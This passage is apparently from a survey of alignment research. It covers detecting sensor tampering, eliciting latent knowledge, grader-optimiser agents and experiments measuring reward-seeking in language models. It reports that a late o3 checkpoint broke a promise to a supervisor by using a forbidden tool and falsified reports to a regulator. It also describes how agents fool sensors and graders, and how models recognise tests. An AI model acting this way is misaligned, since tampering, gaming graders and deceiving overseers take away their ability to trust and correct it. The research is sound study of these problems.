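| Probing for evidence of tampering | The difference between trusted programs and untrusted ones with mixed measurements | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probing | The difference between trusted positives and untrusted positives, real and fake together | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Whether all three measurements are positive, leaving out untrusted programs where they are | 0.89 |

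The best method relies on failed tampering. If a program fools one measurement but not the other two, the measurements disagree, so the developers know that something went wrong, even without knowing where the diamond is. A probe that recognises the internal signs of these failures may also recognise successful tampering. Extra sensors therefore have a second use, because each one is another chance for tampering to fail visibly.

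A fourth method erases the part of the network's internal state that encodes whether all three measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted programs. It also did better than training on the trusted set alone or using the measurement predictor unchanged, and it outperformed the other methods when fakes were common relative to real positives.

A detector needs a cut-off score. To choose one, the team fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores, one for the fakes and one for the real positives, and aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The two best methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

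The ceiling for each method is a probe trained on the true labels. The team used the same ceiling for three other datasets, where the methods did worse.

| Data | Hidden fact | Measurements | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Whether it made the money | An auditor's three checks | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the simple baselines; the ceiling was almost perfect |
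| Instructions for rewriting a text | Whether the text met a certain condition | Three features of the rewritten text | Probing for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Computer functions | Whether the function is correct | Between 5 and 10 test cases | No method beat the baselines |

Roger and colleagues write in their results that no method came close to the ceiling on the vault and the stories, but in their discussion they write that the best almost matched it. The methods probably did poorly on the computer functions because a function with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others, so mixed results there are not a sign of tampering.

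The detectors were also never tested against an agent that was training to avoid them. Such an agent would learn to fool all the sensors at once, which would remove the mixed results that the best method relies on. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of fooling each of three sensors, it fools some but not all of them in 27% of its attempts. At 99%, that falls to 3%. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a separate copy of the model to tamper in a safe setting, to provide more examples.

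They don't aim for a worst-case guarantee. They argue that reliable tampering detection would solve the ordinary version of the problem in nearly all cases where the outcome is concrete and sensors can measure it soon afterwards. This includes running a power plant, where meters can show whether the plant is generating electricity unless someone has tampered with them, but excludes research whose value becomes clear only years later.

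### Language models with a planted quirk

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues deliberately created the gap between a model's answers and its knowledge. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether probes could recover the right answer from the network's internal numbers when the model gave the wrong one.

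Probes usually could, especially in the network's middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between prompts that produce true answers and prompts that produce false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The 75% figure is more relevant to the SmartVault, where the reporter learns from easy questions and has to answer hard ones.

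The result supports the hope that networks generalise in the way we want, at least in these models. But the models had learned to answer correctly as well as incorrectly, so the right answer was probably easy to find inside them. People could also check the answers to the questions. In the SmartVault, the predictor may represent the theft in terms that no person has ever used.

### A theorem about correct feedback

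*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem using the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to study tampering. The paper defines an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it is the value the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken signal can give an honest answer that is false.

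If an agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, its honest answer is provably the true one. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a good way to teach honesty, but developers can reward only the answers their evaluator judges to be true.

Let $Y$ be the true answer, $E$ the evaluator's best guess and $D$ the agent's answer. Compare two goals:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = Y, \qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E,$$

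with each equal to 0 otherwise. Suppose that the evaluator is right about everything in training and wrong about something outside it. During training $E$ always equals $Y$, so the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ everywhere gets a perfect training score, then repeats the evaluator's mistakes in new situations. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator, a general version of the human simulator. If a training method might produce any agent with a perfect score, it might produce this one. No method of that kind can therefore guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

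One example is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are right. The agent then examines code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest agent would report the bug, but an agent that had learned to simulate the engineer's evaluations would approve the code because the engineer would.

The result is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, because every agent that earns the maximum reward is then dishonest. Suppose the evaluator always accepts a glass copy as the diamond. An agent that has learned this must say "yes" to maximise its reward. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator picks the wrong answer in a random 5% of cases, the true answer is still the best guess at its verdict, so honesty still earns the most reward.

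The main theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that training doesn't favor any agent with a perfect score over another. Real training algorithms tend to produce some networks rather than others with the same score, and the theorem doesn't rule out that they tend to produce honest ones. It also doesn't give the probability of an evaluation simulator. Its practical lesson is that a guarantee has to come from something other than correct answers to the training questions.

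Several approaches fall outside the theorem's assumptions. A penalty on the reporter's complexity or internal workings can distinguish between agents that behave identically, though the contest's counterexamples show how hard it is to find a penalty that always favours honesty. An evaluator that is right in every situation would also avoid the problem, but it would make the agent's answers unnecessary. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that only predict and have no goals of their own, so building such a system does not avoid the problem.

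They suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to provide feedback that depends on more than behaviour. The probes in the Redwood and "quirky" experiments read internal states, as do activation oracles (2025), language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An activation oracle is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues proposed, and it has the same problem if its training answers cover only cases that people can check.

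Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. A method that gets around their theorem would still have to find what represents the diamond in a predictor that may have no variable for it.

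## The diamond-maximising agent: wanting the goal or wanting the grade

Even if a predictor represents the diamond, developers still have to build an agent that acts on that representation. To get an agent that makes diamonds, they could try to build one that aims at diamonds or one that aims at high grades from an evaluator of diamond-making plans. In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an agent aiming at high grades would look for plans that fool its evaluator, and that improving the evaluator would not end the conflict between them. Critics replied that an agent that aims at diamonds may be just as hard to build. In 2026, researchers found that one language model followed its grader more strongly in the later stages of training.

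### The hope that prediction supplies the values

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to be optimistic about the first agent. Wentworth argues that a system trained only to predict may form a simple internal representation of human values, and that further training could make this representation the system's objective.

The argument starts with a model that simulates every molecule in a forest. It could predict whatever the trees do, but no single part of it stands for "tree", so engineers couldn't easily locate the trees in it. In many neural networks trained to predict, by contrast, one neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees.

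Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. A distant observer can learn nothing useful from the exact positions of a tree's molecules, because the motion of the air in between drowns out their effects. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it predicts better if it stores summaries, and networks of different designs should arrive at similar ones. Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will contain a simple representation of human values.

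The next step is to train a system on data about what people want, while giving it access to the predictor. Any such data is only a proxy. People's ratings of plans, for example, include their mistakes. The new system could fit the ratings by using the predictor's concept of human values, or by modelling how people produce ratings, mistakes included. Wentworth hopes that the ratings will be too noisy for training to favour the second option, which resembles the SmartVault's human simulator. The data would have to be good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal the rating process, and Wentworth acknowledges that such data may not exist.

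A calculation with invented numbers shows how a learner could start by favouring a model of people's true values and later switch to a model of the rating process. Suppose people misjudge 1% of plans in a predictable way, and random slips flip 20% of all ratings. On a predictably misjudged plan, the process model predicts the rating correctly 80% of the time and the values model 20% of the time. Averaged over all plans, each rating therefore favours the process model by $0.01 \times 0.6 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.0083 in log-probability. If the process takes 120 more bits to describe than the values do, an ideal Bayesian learner starts with a preference of $120 \ln 2$, about 83, for the values model. It would switch to the process model after about 10,000 ratings. If the process took only 12 extra bits, it would switch after about 1,000. The learner therefore favours the values model for far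 fewer ratings if the predictor also has a simple concept of the rating process.

Wentworth gives this second step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the first one does, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Developers could improve the odds by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But this also selects systems that only appear to work, and Wentworth expects that kind of deception, intentional or not, to be the main way the path fails.

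### Judging outcomes and pursuing them

By 2023, language models could give sensible verdicts on many everyday moral questions. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued that this was progress on alignment. He reasoned that if a model such as GPT-4 can judge outcomes roughly as people would, developers have something close to a usable measure of human values. Earlier writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, had seemed to expect that such a measure would be hard to specify. Yudkowsky replied that a capable AI would naturally understand human values, and that the difficulty had always been getting those values into its preferences rather than just its predictions.

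The two positions are partly compatible. Good verdicts make Wentworth's first step more plausible, because a model could hardly give them without representing something close to human values. They also give developers a better evaluator to train with. But they don't show that an agent trained on the verdicts will pursue what the verdicts measure, which is Wentworth's second step. They also don't show that the evaluator will stay accurate under optimisation, which the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" failed to do.

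### Why an agent might search for its evaluator's mistakes

Turner's argument begins with a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She might raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about what she would think of each plan and uses a mental model of her to predict it. Both children may do their homework, but only the second has a reason to look for plans that she would mistakenly rate highly.

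In the diamond version, one part of an AI system, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Let $D(p)$ be the number of diamonds that plan $p$ would really produce and $e(p)$ the grader's error. An actor that aims at the highest grade looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_p G(p) = \arg\max_p\,[D(p) + e(p)].$$

A plan can score well because it produces many diamonds or because the grader badly overestimates it. The table gives an invented example.

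| Plan | Diamonds produced | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Build one factory | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Build ten factories | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Carry out a long series of steps that confuses the grader | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The actor chooses the third plan even if it can predict that the plan will produce no diamonds. Turner calls such an agent a grader-optimiser. An agent that aims at diamonds could use the same grader for advice, but it would have a reason to reject the third plan once it recognised the mistake.

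If the designers correct this error, the grader-optimiser moves on to the next-largest one. The number of plans also grows exponentially with their length. Ten possible actions at each of 100 steps give $10^{100}$ plans, and the actor needs to find only one that the grader greatly overestimates. In an extreme version of the example, the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years studying each plan. Turner argues that some plan would still impair their thinking and lead them to give it a huge score. He considers it wasteful as well as dangerous for one part of the system to look for errors while another tries to prevent them.

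This problem can arise without tampering. Turner's actor may care only about the grade that the original grader would give, and have no interest in changing the grader's code or the number it displays. Everitt and colleagues studied scoring plans with today's evaluator as a remedy for reward tampering, but that doesn't help here because the third plan in the table gets its high grade from today's evaluator.

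The argument is compatible with evaluating plans. Someone who thinks of three ways to get to the shop and picks the one that feels best is using a grade, but their aim is to reach the shop. Turner uses "grader-optimiser" only for agents that plan in order to get a high evaluation. People usually consider only a few plans, and most of their effort goes into thinking of sensible ones. On this view, an agent that cares about diamonds would also avoid lines of thought it expected to mislead it, because following them would lead to fewer diamonds.

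Turner also argues that values don't have to be perfect, whereas a grader under unlimited search does. He describes values as influences on decisions that become active in certain situations. Suppose a person has a strange extra value that takes over whenever they see one QR code. If they never see the code, their life may be much the same as it would be without that value. An equally rare flaw in a grader would be more dangerous, because a grader-optimiser would search for inputs that trigger it.

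An agent that aims at grades would behave as described above, but training on a grader's scores might not produce such an agent. It might instead produce one that aims at diamonds or at pictures of diamonds, or one that has no such definite goal. Turner thought that developers should not try to build grader-optimisers and that ordinary training would probably not produce them. Turner expected even systems trained with elaborate human oversight to come to aim at things in the world rather than at grades.

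### Is it easier to instil values than to build a good grader?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that a grader-optimiser might trick its grader but asked what the alternative was. He argued that in nearly every proposal, people supply information about what is good, and that information shapes the agent. If the process goes slightly wrong, the agent pursues something slightly different. The mother who tries to raise a hard-working child might instead raise one who values difficulty for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses as their marks fall.

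The same thing could happen with diamonds. Suppose that during training the agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. They have strengthened a tendency to make pictures of diamonds. Or suppose the agent is trying to make pretty, transparent rocks, and the developers reward it because its plans produce diamonds. Once it is more capable, it might fill the universe with clear quartz. Neither agent cares about a grade, but each would pursue its mistaken aim as hard as a grader-optimiser pursues its score. Turner tolerates imperfect values when an influence is missing or rarely active, but that doesn't extend to an agent whose main value is wrong.

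Developers who want to avoid these mistakes need an evaluator that detects the picture during training, so they have to do much of the work of building a robust grader anyway. Shah's own plan was to oversee training with the best grader available and accept whatever motivations resulted. A grader-optimiser could still be acceptable if the grader was good enough that the agent couldn't exploit its errors. Such a grader could examine the reasoning behind each plan, or even the agent's whole training history, as well as the finished plan. In the table's third plan, it would have access to the actor's reasons for including the confusing steps.

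An agent with the right values does seem to have one advantage. Its evaluator has to be reliable only for what the agent does in training, while a grader-optimiser's evaluator has to be reliable for every plan the agent considers afterwards, including plans it thinks of once it is much more intelligent. Shah replied that becoming more intelligent is risky for both kinds of agent. People who could edit their own brains might easily destroy what they cared about, and an agent with good values would need similar caution. A good grader could also reject plans that made the agent more capable without improving the grader as well.

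That reply narrows the advantage, but the grader would have to make those refusals correctly while the agent searched for a version of the plan that the grader would approve. An agent that cares about diamonds has no such reason to look for a loophole. Shah's objection is strongest against the assumption that developers can produce that agent. Turner admitted to having no perfect method, but for the child suggested praise and sweets at the right moments, with an explanation of what they were for. Turner also pointed out that some people care about working hard, so such minds are possible. Their existence does not show how reliably training would make a very different kind of system care about its goal.

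### Learned values still need something to evaluate plans

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, doubts that the two designs are as different as Turner suggests. In people, the grader is roughly the feeling that a plan is a good idea. People do what they feel motivated to do, so in this sense any planner chooses by an internal grade, and Byrnes doesn't think a general AI could feasibly be built any other way. A hedonist also thinks about their own feelings and makes good feelings the goal. Byrnes thinks Turner's argument switches between these two cases, and that only the second describes an agent that wants the grade.

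So an agent with learned values still has one process that comes up with plans and another that evaluates them. The first can come up with a plan that the second overrates, as when someone talks themselves into a bad investment. Byrnes agrees that optimising against some kinds of grader is likely to end in catastrophe. But a grader can also develop gradually through learning, as the agent becomes able to think of more kinds of plan, rather than being a simple, fixed function that people write in advance.

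Turner answered that a person's values don't work as a function that grades every possible plan sensibly. Searching all plans for the one that someone's values rate highest would probably return rubbish, such as a plan that leaves the person twitching on the floor. People avoid this because they never run that search. If Turner is right, safety depends on how the agent generates plans as well as on what it values, and Byrnes's point that the grader and planner develop together becomes more important.

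Wei Dai, a computer scientist, doubted that limiting the search would be enough. The more widely people search for plans, the more likely they are to find an unusually good one, but also one that exploits a flaw in their judgement. People have learned values and search only a little, yet they regularly fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. An AI that limited its search could also lose out to a rival that searched more freely.

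Turner replied that people deliberately design many of the ideas that lead others astray, but conceded that Dai's example of religions was a reason to think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed. Dai also asked why a wide search with careful checking should not count as grader-optimisation. Turner's answer again depends on motive. A person who searches widely for a good career would not want the plan that their own judgement overrates most, whereas a grader-optimiser would.

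This raises the question of what an agent that reflects on its own judgement would count as an error. Shah imagined an agent with diamond values that discovers a cheaper process which leaves impurities in the stones. Across a vast number of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is large, so the agent has to decide how impure a diamond can be. In searching for efficiency, it is in effect also searching for weak points in its concept of a diamond, and it has to strengthen the concept in response. A reflective grader-optimiser might be careful too. If it aims to believe that it has many diamonds, it might first study whether electrodes in its brain would produce the right experience.

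One commenter suggested defining errors as departures from the values a person would hold after ideal reflection. Dai found this tempting but objected that people don't know what those values are, and that they were correcting their own judgement long before anyone proposed the idea. The difficulty may be manageable for diamonds, because an agent can test a stone's hardness and composition, and its makers can specify the required purity in advance. Neither an agent meant to pursue human values nor its makers have a comparable test, so the diamond example makes the first agent look easier to build than it would be for the aims people care about most.

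### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Whether training produces agents that follow their graders is partly an empirical question. An agent that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two kinds of agent by changing what a language model believes its grader rewards. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

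The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treat a false claim as ordinary fact. The documents describe what the grader prefers but do not show AI models acting on those preferences, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Telling the model about its grader in a prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

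A single false belief would still be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents state that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, and the model starts using them. It might be pleasing the grader, or it might have concluded that users like double quotation marks too. The researchers therefore gave a second party the opposite preference and trained two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature and the other party prefers its opposite. The second copy's documents reverse this. If the first copy uses the feature in a share $a$ of its attempts and the second copy in a share $b$, the measure is the difference between their log-odds:

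$$\Delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied this method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It tested three harmless choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. The documents set the grader against the company's leadership, the users or a fictional European law. The average gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints against all three. When the documents instead set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

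Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
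|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before training on the documents. The main effect was therefore that the model became honest when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. It behaved similarly when it could avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator. A developer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily have mistaken it for a commitment to honesty.

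Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the results for the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over the users, possibly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. The researchers also tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

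The increase over o3's training was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and smaller or uncertain on the other two. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often. The team examined these and other explanations and found that none accounted for the results, but all the evidence on the trend comes from one training run.

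*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3 but did not reproduce the o3 result. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The failure counts against the idea that any such training makes a model a reward-seeker. It doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two training runs may differ in length, in tasks or in how much the model knew about graders.

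### What the measurements say about Turner's agent

The o3 result is evidence against the expectation that training won't produce anything like a grader-optimiser, but it doesn't establish that the late checkpoint was one. The measure detects behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader, whatever the reason. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other aim, and the researchers' definition deliberately covers both. A model could also follow a learned rule about doing what graders reward without searching for plans that its grader would overrate. Turner's argument is about that search, which these experiments don't measure.

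The result bears more directly on Wentworth's hope, which depends on training finding the concept of human values before it finds a model of the process that produces the rewards. Højmark and colleagues argue that the grader, like the user and the developer, is a natural abstraction for a language model, because the grader determines the model's reward. If so, the network has simple concepts of both the grader and human values. In the calculation above, that is the case in which the process takes only a few extra bits to describe and the window closes early.

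Shah's plan to oversee training with a robust grader also becomes harder to check. A reward-seeker can earn full reward in training, as Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator does, so a good training record is weak evidence of what it will do when no grader is present or when it believes grading no longer matters. Shah would presumably reply that a sufficiently good grader should stay in place after training, but the outcome would then depend on the model continuing to believe the grader is there.

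### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread in training without anyone intending it, and some recent work tries to predict which habits will. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of a language model's attempts, with an average advantage $\bar A$ over the group's mean reward. Each batch of training then raises the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely it is, by

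$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar A,$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training method. If the behaviour scores $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, its advantage is $g(1-\pi)$, so its log-odds grow at a rate proportional to $g\,\pi(1-\pi)$. For the same $g$, a behaviour that appears in half of attempts grows about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A rare habit can therefore stay almost invisible for a long time and then spread quickly. Using both the starting share and the advantage predicted changes in behaviour better than using the starting share alone. Luo and colleagues' check on robots, which compares the average scores of different outcomes before training, relies on the same principle.

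This formula suggests why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose 5% of attempts in each training environment use a trick that works only there, 0.1% of attempts in every environment involve reasoning about what the grader wants, and both have the same advantage. With one environment, the trick gains log-weight 50 times as fast. With $n$ environments and a fixed number of batches, each trick gains log-weight only during its own environment's share of the training, while reasoning about the grader gains it throughout. Reasoning about the grader therefore gains faster once $0.001n > 0.05$, or $n > 50$. If it were ten times rarer at the start, this would take more than 500 environments.

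The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at first, enough variety in training can make it dominate. On a log-log plot of its initial frequency against training variety, the boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

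The prediction is consistent with the rise in o3, but nobody varied the number of environments in that run, so it can't show that the number caused the rise. The simple calculation also assumes that a lesson about graders in one environment transfers fully to the others. Variety favours any strategy that works in every environment, which includes doing what the developers intend if that always earns full reward. That strategy may also start out more common. Reward-seeking gains on it only where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend, or where thinking about the grader is a quicker way to find out what the task requires.

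Other motives could benefit in the same way. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously a wider group of similar motives, which carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, while another agent might seek high reward so that its present behaviour survives training. The two could be hard to tell apart during training, and a test that changes only the agent's beliefs about the grader might give the same result for both.

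Training can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved results on dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Turner would hope for this result from well-chosen rewards. But a reward-seeking model that recognised the tests could also score well on them. Researchers could take copies of the model from before and after this training and train them on documents that make opposing claims about its grader. This would help show how much of the improvement depends on what the model thinks is being graded.
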